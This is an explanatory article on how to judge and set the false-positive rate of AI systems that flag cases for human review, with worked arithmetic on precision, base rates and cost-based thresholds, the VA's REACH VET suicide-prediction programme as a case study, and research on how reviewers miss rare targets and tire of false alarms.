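# Tolerance for false positives when AI systems flag cases for human review

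## What a flag is and how its errors are counted

Many organisations use software to search a very large number of cases for the few that a person should look at. Hospital systems scan patient records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Banks search payments for laundered money, police cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist, and companies that run chatbots search conversations for threats of violence. The software only flags the case, and a member of staff then examines it.

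A false positive is a flag on a case with nothing wrong, and in many of these systems most flags are false positives. Complaints about them usually cite the percentage of flags that are false, such as nine alerts in ten. Whether that percentage is as bad as it sounds depends on a few quantities that are simple to define, though surveys of doctors show that people easily confuse them.

### From score to action

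An AI system that flags cases for human review gives each case a score that rises the more the case looks like the ones its makers want to find. The system flags every case that scores at or above a threshold somebody has chosen. A reviewer then opens the flagged case, often with information the system did not have. If the reviewer sees cause for concern, a follow-up action comes next, such as a course of antibiotics, a frozen account or a police visit.

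Suppose a bank's software scores payments from 0 to 100 and flags any that score 80 or higher. A customer receives an unusually large transfer, which scores 86. An analyst opens the account, sees that the customer sold a flat last week and closes the alert. The flag was a false positive, but it took only a few minutes of the analyst's time and did not affect the customer. If the analyst had overlooked the sale and the bank had frozen the account, the same false positive would have left the customer unable to use the money in it.

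The reviewer also distinguishes a system that flags from one that decides. A program that declines a card payment within a second, before anyone could look, is deciding. A flagging system leaves the follow-up action to a person who can refuse it. In practice the difference can be small, because if reviewers approve every flag, the software is effectively deciding. A flagging system always decides alone which cases to leave unflagged. Nobody reviews those cases, so a real case that it misses stays hidden unless someone discovers it another way, as when a nurse notices that a patient is getting worse.

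### The four outcomes

A case is either real or not, and the system either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows how many of each occur in a hypothetical system that checks 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are real cases.

| | Real case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 4,950 (false positives) | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 94,050 (true negatives) | 94,150 |
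| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Four shares summarise the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags: 900 of 1,000, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 94,050 of 99,000, or 95%. The other 5% is the false-positive rate.
- Precision is the share of flags that are real cases: 900 of 5,850, or about 15%. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.
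- The base rate is the share of real cases among everyone checked: 1,000 of 100,000, or 1%. Medicine calls it prevalence.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the columns of the table, and precision from its top row. The three measures are therefore shares of different groups of people, and most of the confusion about flags comes from this difference.

Precision is easier for an organisation to measure than sensitivity. It can calculate precision from a record of what reviewers found, but for sensitivity it also needs the number in the bottom left cell, the 100 real cases that nobody examined. About one in 940 unflagged people is a real case, so an auditor who checked 1,000 of them at random could expect to find roughly one. The counts also depend on what the organisation accepts as a real case. A bank that counts every payment it reports to the authorities will have a higher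 precision than a bank that counts only payments that led to a conviction, even if both run the same software.

### Moving the threshold

Real cases tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly. The system flags more of both if the organisation lowers the threshold, and fewer of both if it raises it. Here is the invented system again at three thresholds, with the same 100,000 people and 1,000 real cases.

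| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real cases missed | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 99.5% | 400 | 495 | 55% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 100 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Low | 98% | 80% | 20 | 19,800 | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from the high setting to the middle one finds 300 more real cases and adds 4,455 false positives, about 15 for each case gained. Lowering it again to the low setting finds only 80 more real cases and adds 14,850 false positives, about 186 for each. Whether either change is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the table doesn't show.

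The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows every such setting at once, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* explains that each point on the curve is a different threshold applied to the same group of patients. *Deepfake*, a review that includes the measures used for detection software, derives the two ends of the curve. At the lowest threshold the system flags everything, so both rates are 100%, and at the highest it flags nothing, so both are zero. Between the ends, a good system's curve bends towards the top left corner, where sensitivity is high and the false-positive rate is low.

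Developers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. A value of 0.5 means that the scores carry no information, and 1 means that they separate real cases from harmless ones perfectly. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is a fair way to compare how well two systems rank the same people. But it covers all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use, and it does not depend on the base rate, so a buyer who knows only that a system has an AUROC of 0.95 cannot work out how many of its flags will be false.

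### What the base rate does to precision

Precision follows from the other three shares by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

Precision is the number of real cases the system flags divided by the number of all cases it flags, real and harmless. With a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the system correctly flags 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 of all cases and wrongly flags 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495. Precision is then 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0495) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0585, or about 15%.

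The arithmetic is easier to follow as counts of people. Each case in the next table has 100,000 people, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Only the proportion of real cases changes.

| Base rate | Real cases | Real cases flagged | Harmless people flagged | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 | 15% |
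| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 | 1.8% |

The software has the same error rates in all three rows, but the proportion of harmless people changes. With these error rates, false flags outnumber true ones when the base rate is below about 5.3%, and most of the things that organisations search for are rarer than that. The reviewers' workload hardly shrinks as real cases become rarer. The third row has 90% fewer real cases than the second, yet the number of flags falls only from 5,850 to 5,085.

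When cases are rare, better sensitivity raises precision very little. At a base rate of 0.1%, a system that flagged every real case would still have a precision of only about 2%. For half of its flags to be real, it would need a specificity of about 99.9%, which means flagging fewer than one harmless person in 1,000 instead of the current 50. Even small differences in specificity affect precision noticeably. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, a paper on interpreting test results, gives the example of a mammogram with the same 90% sensitivity and 1% base rate but a specificity of 91%, which has a precision of about 9% instead of 15%.

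A base rate measured in one place doesn't guarantee a system's precision in another, and a change in the population can lower precision even if nobody has changed the system.

### Why "95% accurate" says little

A supplier who calls a system "95% accurate" might mean its sensitivity, its specificity or the share of all cases it gets right. None of these is the probability that a flagged person is a real case. In the three rows above, the share of cases the system gets right stays between 94.5% and 95%, while precision falls from 67% to 1.8%. The overall figure is also a poor guide because, at a base rate of 1%, a program that never flagged anybody would be right 99% of the time.

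People who hear "95%" still tend to take it as the probability that the flag is true. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect. The listener focuses on the test result and ignores how rare the condition was to begin with. The best evidence comes from medicine, where interpreting tests is part of the job. An article from the Association for Psychological Science recounts an early demonstration that David Eddy published in 1982. Eddy told American physicians that 1% of women had breast cancer, that a mammogram detected 80% of cancers and that it gave a false alarm in 9.6% of healthy women. About 95 in 100 physicians put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at around 75%. The correct answer is 7.7%. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* notes that Eddy's sample was informal, but later, larger surveys found much the same thing.

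Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 American primary-care practitioners about a hypothetical test for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. The test detected every case and had a specificity of 95%. The practitioners' median estimate of the chance that a person with a positive result had the disease was 95%. The correct answer was 2%, because among 1,000 people the test would be positive for the one who is ill and for about 50 who are not.

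That answer matches the specificity exactly, which suggests that respondents had confused the chance of a negative result in someone healthy with the chance of illness in someone with a positive result. A French-language survey shows this confusion more directly, because the sensitivity, specificity and precision of its test were far enough apart to tell one mistake from another. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023) described a COVID-19 test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, in a setting where someone with a positive result had a 26% chance of being infected. Of 681 respondents, 15% answered within five percentage points of the correct figure, 38% within one point of the sensitivity, and 11% within one point of the specificity.

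Of the respondents who had correctly picked out the definition of precision, a third still gave the sensitivity when they had to produce a number. The median confidence in the answers was 80 out of 100. Most of the respondents were students and all were volunteers, so the exact shares may not hold for practising doctors, but other studies show the same general pattern. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* (Whiting, Davenport and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 24 studies. In the 13 that reported how many health professionals got the probability right, the share ranged from 0% to 61%. Most of the errors were overestimates.

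Outside a quiz, reviewers also have to estimate the base rate themselves. When Morgan and colleagues described a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors, the median guess at her chance of breast cancer before any test was 5%, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% in the research evidence. Someone who starts with an estimate that much too high will overrate a positive result even if their arithmetic is correct.

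People are better at Bayesian reasoning problems, such as working out the chance that a positive result is correct, when the figures are given as counts of people instead of probabilities. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of participants solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with counts. Training people to turn probabilities into counts helps more. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram from probabilities, and 87% could after this training.

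All of this concerns answers to written questions. A bank analyst who closes false alerts all day learns the system's precision from experience and is unlikely to believe that 95% of its alerts are real. The risk of this mistake is greater for people who rarely see a flag or who buy a system based on its advertised accuracy.

### When is a system flagging too much?

A system with a precision of 15% can still be useful to reviewers. At a base rate of 1%, reviewers using the invented system examine 5,850 people and find 900 of the 1,000 real cases. If they had picked 5,850 people at random, they would have found about 58.

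A very different test can have the same precision, so precision alone is not enough to tell the two apart. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* gives the example of a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The chance of a fracture before the scan is 5%, and the scan has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%, so its precision is again about 15%. Out of 100,000 such patients, the scan would flag 28,000, nearly five times as many as the invented system flags, and it would miss a larger share of the real cases.

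Higher precision also doesn't necessarily mean a better system. In the earlier table, the high threshold raised precision to 55% but increased the number of missed real cases from 100 to 400. That trade-off is terrible if the cases are patients with sepsis, but it may be a good one if they are slightly late tax returns. Low precision alone therefore does not show that a system flags too much.

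## Choosing the threshold from the costs of the two errors

Setting a threshold means deciding how many false positives to accept to catch one more real case. Decision theory expresses this tradeoff as the lowest probability of being real at which a case should be flagged. The calculation is short, but the consequences of each error are hard to estimate, especially what happens to a person after being flagged.

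### Acting without review

Suppose a system acts on cases by itself. Let p be the probability that a case is real, L the loss from missing a real case, and D the harm of acting against someone who isn't one. L counts only the loss that action would have prevented, so if the treatment for a disease doesn't work, L is zero however bad the disease is. Acting brings an expected gain of p × L and an expected harm of (1 − p) × D. The gain is larger when

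p > D ÷ (D + L)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so both can be measured in any common unit. If L is 1,000 and D is 500, the system should act when the probability is above 500 ÷ 1,500, or 33%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a medical example in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure. The patient should then have the procedure if the risk of cancer is above 20%.

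Doctors call this probability the treatment threshold. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended the idea to deciding whether to run a test before treating. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the rule for machine learning.

Ignoring the rule can be expensive. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for a programming library, uses records of 1,000 German borrowers, 300 of them bad risks. Lending to a bad risk costs five times as much as refusing a good one, so the rule sets the threshold at a one in six chance, or 17%, that the borrower is a bad risk. (The tutorial gives one in five, but odds of 1 to 5 are a probability of one in six.) With the library's default threshold of 50%, the errors on the test borrowers cost 232 units. Refusing all of them would have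 cost 175 units, one for each good risk. A threshold tuned to the costs reduced the total to 134.

The tuned threshold was 2%, far below the formula's 17%. The formula assumes that scores are calibrated, so that about 10% of the cases scored 10% are real, and this model's scores probably were not. Even a well-calibrated model can lose its calibration when the population changes. Tuning can also go wrong if it uses the same cases the model learned from, which in the tutorial gave a threshold of 28% instead of 2%.

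### What review adds to the formula

A flagging system needs a different rule, because most false positives end with the reviewer. Four more quantities describe the review:

- c is the cost of reviewing one case.
- h is the harm to a harmless person from the flag alone, such as a delayed payment or an alarming phone call.
- s is the reviewer's sensitivity, the share of flagged real cases that the reviewer recognises.
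- f is the share of flagged harmless cases that the reviewer wrongly confirms.

Flagging a real case gains s × L, since the reviewer has to recognise it before anyone can act. Flagging a harmless case does harm h, plus a further D in the fraction f of cases where the reviewer gets it wrong. The review costs c either way. A flag is therefore worthwhile when p × s × L is greater than c + (1 − p) × (h + fD), which rearranges to

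p > (c + h + fD) ÷ (sL + h + fD)

If L is again 1,000, and a review costs 5, is always correct and does no harm, the threshold is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%. At that threshold, the organisation accepts 199 false positives to find one more real case.

Real reviewers are less reliable. Suppose they recognise 80% of real cases and wrongly confirm 2% of harmless ones. Suppose also that a flag alone does a harm of 10 and a wrongful action does a harm of 500. The numerator is now 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 and the denominator is 800 + 10 + 10 = 820, so the threshold is about 3%, or 32 false positives for one more real case. This is still far more tolerant than the 33% threshold for acting without review, which allows only two.

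The next table starts from those figures and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Threshold | False positives accepted for one more real case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 32 |
| Reviewers recognise 40% of real cases, not 80% | 6.0% | 16 |
| A review costs 50, not 5 | 8.5% | 11 |
| Reviewers wrongly confirm 20% of harmless cases, not 2% | 12.6% | 7 |
| A wrongful action does a harm of 5,000, not 500 | 12.6% | 7 |
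| Reviewers confirm every flag | 34% | 2 |

Careless reviewing and harsh follow-up actions raise the threshold in the same way, because the formula multiplies f by D. If both want to flag at 3%, a police force that raids homes needs much more careful reviewers than a clinic that makes phone calls. The threshold in the last row is close to the 33% for acting without review, so an organisation whose reviewers approve everything is flagging far too many people if it keeps a low threshold because "a human checks every case".

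The formula treats a reviewer as a test with fixed error rates. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* criticises this assumption in Pauker and Kassirer's model. Many medical tests give a range of results, and the best cutoff for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. A model that ignores this recommends too little testing. Similarly, reviewers who can ask for stronger evidence when a case has a low score should wrongly confirm fewer of the doubtful cases, so the right threshold would be somewhat lower than the formula suggests.

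### The next flag and the average flag

The threshold applies to the least likely case that the system still flags. It isn't a target for precision, which can mislead because it is an average over all flags, including the obvious ones. In the previous section's invented system, with 1,000 real cases among 100,000 people, precision at the low threshold was about 5%, above the required 3%. But the 14,930 flags added by moving from the middle threshold to the low one contained only 80 real cases, a precision of about 0.5%. The average was above 3% only because it included the 900 real cases that the middle threshold had already found.

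The choice depends on how many extra false positives come with each extra real case when the threshold is lowered. The number was about 15 between the high and middle thresholds and about 186 between the middle and low ones. With the imperfect reviewers, up to 32 are acceptable, so the middle threshold is the best of the three. With perfect, harmless review, up to 199 are acceptable, so the low threshold is slightly better. If the system acted without review, only two would be acceptable, and the organisation should choose the high threshold. The software and the people are the same in all three cases, so the best threshold differs only because of what happens after a flag.

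The ROC curve gives the same result as a slope, the sensitivity gained for each unit of false-positive rate. It is worth lowering the threshold further as long as the slope is steeper than

(harmless cases ÷ real cases) × (cost of a false flag ÷ gain from a true flag)

The example has 99 harmless people for each real case. A false flag costs c + h + fD = 25 and a true flag gains sL − c = 795, so the required slope is 99 × 25 ÷ 795, or about 3.1. The slope between the high and middle thresholds is 6.7, which is above 3.1, and the slope between the middle and low thresholds is 0.5, which is below it, so the middle threshold is again the best of the three.

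If only one person in 1,000 were a real case, the required slope would be about 31 and the high threshold would be the best of the three. The minimum probability would still be 3%, but a person would need a higher score to reach it, so fewer people would.

### Net benefit

An organisation often has to compare several systems, or ask whether a system is worth running at all. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision-curve analysis for this purpose in 2006. It measures a system's net benefit, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines as

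net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w

Here w is the threshold probability p written as odds, p ÷ (1 − p). At a threshold of 3%, w is about 1 to 32, so 32 false positives cancel out one real case. Net benefit is measured in real cases, so a value of 0.007 means the system is as useful as one that finds 7 real cases in every 1,000 people with no false positives.

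The following table gives the invented system's net benefit, measured in real cases per 100,000 people. Each column uses one of the threshold probabilities worked out above. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero at every threshold.

| Setting | 0.5% (perfect review) | 3% (imperfect review) | 33% (no review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 598 | 584 | 353 |
| Middle threshold | 875 | 744 | −1,575 |
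| Low threshold | 881 | 357 | −8,920 |
| Flag everyone | 503 | −2,113 | −48,500 |

A negative net benefit means that the organisation would do better to switch the system off. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities, with lines for flagging everyone and flagging no one. At each threshold, the analyst flags cases that score at or above it and weights false positives by the corresponding odds. A buyer who is unsure how to weigh the two errors can see whether one system is better over the whole plausible range of thresholds.

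### Why F1 and AUROC cannot set a threshold

Machine-learning teams often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 score, a combination of precision and sensitivity. F1 is 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The formula gives a missed case (a false negative) the same weight as a false positive. The invented system has an F1 of 0.57 at the high threshold, 0.26 at the middle one and 0.09 at the low one, so a team using F1 would pick the high threshold and miss 400 of the 1,000 real cases. The team would make the same choice whether the cases were fatal infections or late tax returns, because F1 doesn't include the costs of the two errors.

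Maximising F1 sets a threshold probability that nobody chooses deliberately. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, note that with calibrated scores this threshold is always half of the best F1 value, so it can never be above 50%. It depends on the base rate and the spread of the scores. A system with a best F1 of 0.6 would therefore flag cases with a probability of 30% or more, whether the follow-up action was a phone call or an arrest.

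The AUROC can't determine a threshold either, because it is a single figure for the whole curve. It isn't always enough for choosing between two systems. *Decision curve analysis* cites a comparison of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had the higher AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but its predicted probabilities were less accurate. A doctor who wants to offer a biopsy above a certain risk needs both good ranking and accurate probabilities, and the AUROC measures only ranking.

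### Two thresholds

Some organisations use two thresholds. They take no action on cases below the lower one, send those in the middle to a reviewer and act at once on those above the upper one. Pauker and Kassirer's 1980 paper has the same structure. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower limit, called the testing threshold, tests between the two limits, and treats without a test above the upper limit, called the test-treatment threshold.

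The review formula gives the lower threshold, and comparing immediate action with review gives the upper one. Immediate action saves the cost c and gains an average of (1 − s) × L per real case, because a reviewer would have missed some of them. It also adds an average harm of (1 − f) × D − h per innocent person, because a reviewer would have cleared some of them. With the imperfect reviewers above, immediate action is better when 200p + 5 is greater than 480 × (1 − p), so the upper threshold is about 70%. The organisation would review everything between 3% and 70%. Review is most useful when it can change the outcome. For example, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, describe an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at 76% has no reason to order the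 test.

Above the upper threshold, the software makes the decision, and its errors affect the people it misjudges. The upper threshold is 70% partly because reviewers miss real cases. If they recognised every real case, it would be about 99%, so an organisation considering automating its most obvious cases might do better to train its reviewers.

Muric and Minton study the two-threshold policy for a fixed number of reviews, assuming that reviewers are always right. They measure how many cases are decided correctly, which treats the two errors as equally bad. By that measure, reviewers should take the cases closest to 50%, where the software is most likely to be wrong. If one error is worse than the other, a perfect review prevents an expected loss of p × L or (1 − p) × D, whichever is smaller. That loss is greatest when p = D ÷ (D + L), so in the running example the most valuable cases to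 review are those near 33%.

Reviews can still cost more than they save. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) calculates the break-even price of a review by dividing the reduction in the expected cost of errors by the share of cases sent to a reviewer. If sending 10% of cases to reviewers lowers the average cost of errors by 2 per case, the break-even price is 20 per review.

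A middle zone can also reflect the uncertainty in the software's estimate. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that identifies donated kidneys in the United States that are likely to go to waste, so that the organisations that find recipients can offer them outside the normal waiting-list order. The model recommends an action only if its whole 99% confidence interval lies on one side of the threshold. Otherwise it defers the case, as it did for 6.5% of the kidneys in the test. A second model took the place of the human reviewers, so the study doesn't show how well people would handle the deferred cases.

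### When there are too few reviewers

The formulas so far assume that reviewers have time for every flag. If they can handle only 3,000 cases a month and the best threshold produces 5,850, the organisation has to raise the threshold. Each flag now has a cost beyond c, because it takes the place of another case. Economists call this extra cost a shadow price, and it is added to c in the numerator.

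Suppose the shortage forces the organisation to raise the threshold from 3% to 10%. The top of the fraction must then rise from 25 to 82, so the shadow price is 57. That is also the expected value of reviewing one more case at 10%, after paying the usual 5. The organisation should hire more reviewers as long as an extra review costs less than 62 in total. The 10% threshold reflects the size of the team, but without this calculation a manager might defend it as the right balance between the two errors.

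The shadow price changes with the workload. On a quiet day it is zero, and the threshold can return to 3%. In a system that only flags, reviewers with limited time should start with the cases where a review is expected to save the most, which are not always the most probable ones. A 2% chance of a €50,000 fraud deserves more attention than a 20% chance of a €100 fraud. Working through a long queue can also lower s and raise f, which raises the right threshold further.

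### REACH VET, a system with a mild follow-up

False positives do the least harm when the follow-up action is an offer of help. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a suicide-prevention programme, REACH VET, that works this way. Once a month, a statistical model scores the patients who have used VA health care in the past two years, and the programme flags the 0.1% with the highest scores at each facility. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes how a coordinator then alerts the patient's clinician, who reconsiders the treatment and contacts the patient. The clinician might suggest a safety plan for a crisis, or more regular contact.

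In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) recalculated the original model's scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, the model flagged 6,276 of about 6.28 million patients. Of those flagged, 3.4 died by suicide in the next 30 days, so its precision for deaths was 0.054%. It missed 98.1% of the 179 deaths a month. Even a perfect model's precision could not have exceeded about 2.8%, because the programme flagged about 35 times as many people as died. When suicide attempts were counted as well as deaths, precision rose to 5.2%, or about 18 false positives for each true positive, and the model missed 85.5% of cases.

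These figures would be unacceptable if a flag led to compulsory treatment. Here D and h are small, and a false positive mainly uses staff time. If D and h are close to zero, the flags are worthwhile on average when contacting a real case is worth at least 19 times the cost of a review. If only deaths in the next month counted, it would have to be worth about 1,850 times the cost. Saving a life is easily worth that much, but L includes only losses that the follow-up prevents, so the case for the programme depends on whether contacting people works.

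The evidence is mixed. McCarthy and colleagues compared 40,816 flagged patients with similar patients from before the programme, and used patients just below the threshold in both periods to account for other changes over time. Flagged patients went to more of their appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan. The share with a recorded suicide attempt fell by an extra 5 percentage points after adjustment for age and sex, and by an extra 2 points without it. Deaths did not fall measurably. The size of the effect on attempts is uncertain because the study was not randomised and the groups' trends in attempt rates already differed slightly before the programme could have affected them.

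In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed patients for up to two years and again found no effect on suicide deaths. Their estimate at 12 months ranged from a 6% lower risk to a 67% higher risk. They calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference, so their result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. For now, the argument for the flags depends on fewer suicide attempts and better care.

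REACH VET's developers set its threshold at the top 0.1% of patients because the suicide rate in that group was about 30 times the average, not because they had compared the costs of the two errors. The high rate is a good reason to start with those patients, but it doesn't show where the cutoff should be. Before the programme began, 0.25% of patients in the top group died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.18% of those in the next 0.2%. If contacting the first group is worthwhile, contacting many of the second probably is too, provided that clinicians have the time. In December 2018, clinicians reviewed the care of 87.5% of flagged patients and reached about 61%.

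The definition of a real case also affects precision. In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) trained the model to predict suicide attempts as well as deaths. Among flagged veterans with recent involvement in the criminal justice system, the retrained model's precision was 11.7%, compared with 6.8% for the original model in the 2018 data. Some of that gain is likely to disappear in practice, because they tested the new model on the data used to train it.

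### Objections to setting a threshold by cost

Critics of the method often say that nobody knows the costs. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy, uses net benefit but says that the gains and losses are impossible to measure in most applications. *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls the ratio between gains and losses subjective and says it can be expected to differ between doctors and between patients. It is also hard to compare the harm of a frozen bank account with that of a laundered payment.

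However, choosing a threshold always implies a ratio, even if nobody writes it down. A hospital that stops flagging at 10% is treating one more real case as worth nine false positives, and its staff can ask whether they agree. A rough ratio is often enough. In the invented system, the middle threshold is the best of the three for anyone who would accept between 15 and 186 false positives to find another real case, so two people could disagree by a factor of ten and still choose the same setting. If their ratios fall on opposite sides of one of those limits, the method can't settle the disagreement, but they can see what it is about. Pollack and colleagues treated the harm of needlessly taking a kidney out of the normal order as a stated preference. They set it at half the harm of risking a wasted kidney, then varied it to see how the results changed.

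A second difficulty is that the two costs usually fall on different people, and adding up gains and losses hides this. In breast screening, a woman who has an unnecessary biopsy is also someone the screening might have saved. But a bank customer whose account is frozen by mistake gains little when the bank catches criminals. In the kidney study, a patient near the top of the waiting list misses out on a kidney so that someone further down can have it. At the chosen ratio, the most accurate model identified 3,300 of 4,944 hard-to-place kidneys of reasonable quality, and would have needlessly diverted 1,870 others.

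Missed cases can also be spread unevenly across groups. The charity Disabled American Veterans complained that REACH VET used male veterans as its baseline and ignored military sexual trauma, according to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024). The VA has since launched a new version that includes sexual trauma and partner violence and leaves out race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

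An organisation can respond by counting both errors separately for each group, giving more weight to harm done to people who get nothing in return, and compensating those it wrongs. The weights are a moral judgement, and the people harmed may reasonably want a say in them. Compensation also gives the organisation a reason to keep D low.

The objection from rights is harder to answer. Some people hold that it is wrong to jail an innocent person however many criminals the same policy catches. They object to weighing that harm against benefits at all, so raising D, which a large enough L would still outweigh, does not satisfy them.

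The method can accommodate this view by treating some wrongs as limits rather than costs. An organisation can decide in advance that a flag alone never justifies certain actions. For example, it might require police to have enough other evidence for an arrest before making one. It then uses costs to choose a threshold within those limits. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes something similar for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Errors in critical items such as amounts must stay below a fixed limit, and good results elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it. The proposal is theoretical, and Lonkar has not tested it on a real system.

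A limit of zero would rule out acting at all, since any reviewer who sometimes confirms a case will sometimes be wrong. Even someone who argues from rights therefore has to say how much risk of wronging an innocent person is acceptable, though this limit does not change when L goes up. Proving that a system meets a strict limit is also hard. An auditor who finds no wrongful confirmations among 300 harmless cases still can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a true rate just under 1%.

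Limits of this kind mostly concern the follow-up action, so they are compatible with a low threshold for flagging. But a flag can itself be an intrusion if it means that a stranger reads someone's private messages. The system also scans everyone, including people it never flags, and the formula has no term for that. The scanning is the same at every threshold, so it doesn't affect which one to choose, though it may be a reason not to run the system at all.

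## How reviewers work when most flags are false

The threshold formula treats the reviewers' sensitivity, s, and their rate of wrongful confirmations, f, as fixed, but both depend on what reviewers are given. People miss a larger share of real cases when real cases are rare, respond less to alarms that are usually false, and sometimes accept a flag because a machine raised it. Most of the evidence comes from X-rays, drug warnings and laboratory tasks, so it is a less reliable guide to how people review payments or messages.

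### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that nothing was there when tools were rare. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a similar test with X-rays of luggage. Volunteers missed about 20% of the guns and knives when half the bags contained one, and about 40% when 2% did.

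Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months, as *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* explains. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. The radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers in everyday screening, where *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts the miss rate as high as 30%. The session also differed from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that American airport screeners are susceptible to the same effect.

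When targets become rare, people grow more reluctant to report one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that searchers then find fewer real targets, raise fewer false alarms and look at fewer objects in each image. Some misses come from haste. In one laboratory experiment, observers caught their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often the attention of 60 volunteers drifted while they searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of rare targets to that drift.

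A flagging system partly counteracts the problem, because real cases are more common among flags than in the population. In the invented system, lowering the threshold from the middle setting cuts real cases from 15% of flags to 5%, which makes them harder for reviewers to find. If the base rate is 0.1%, real cases make up less than 2% of flags even at the middle threshold, about as rare as the weapons in the harder luggage test.

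A queue with many real cases can include kinds that reviewers rarely see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer can therefore catch a high share of real cases overall but a very low share of an unusual kind.

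### Alarms that are usually false

Alarm fatigue, or the "cry wolf" effect, is the tendency to ignore alarms, or respond to them late, after many false ones. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues used alarms to interrupt volunteers during a task, and varied how often the alarms were true. About nine in ten volunteers responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. A reviewer who did the same with the invented system would ignore 85% of its flags, including most of the real cases. But the volunteers had little besides the alarm to go on, while a reviewer can usually open the case and check.

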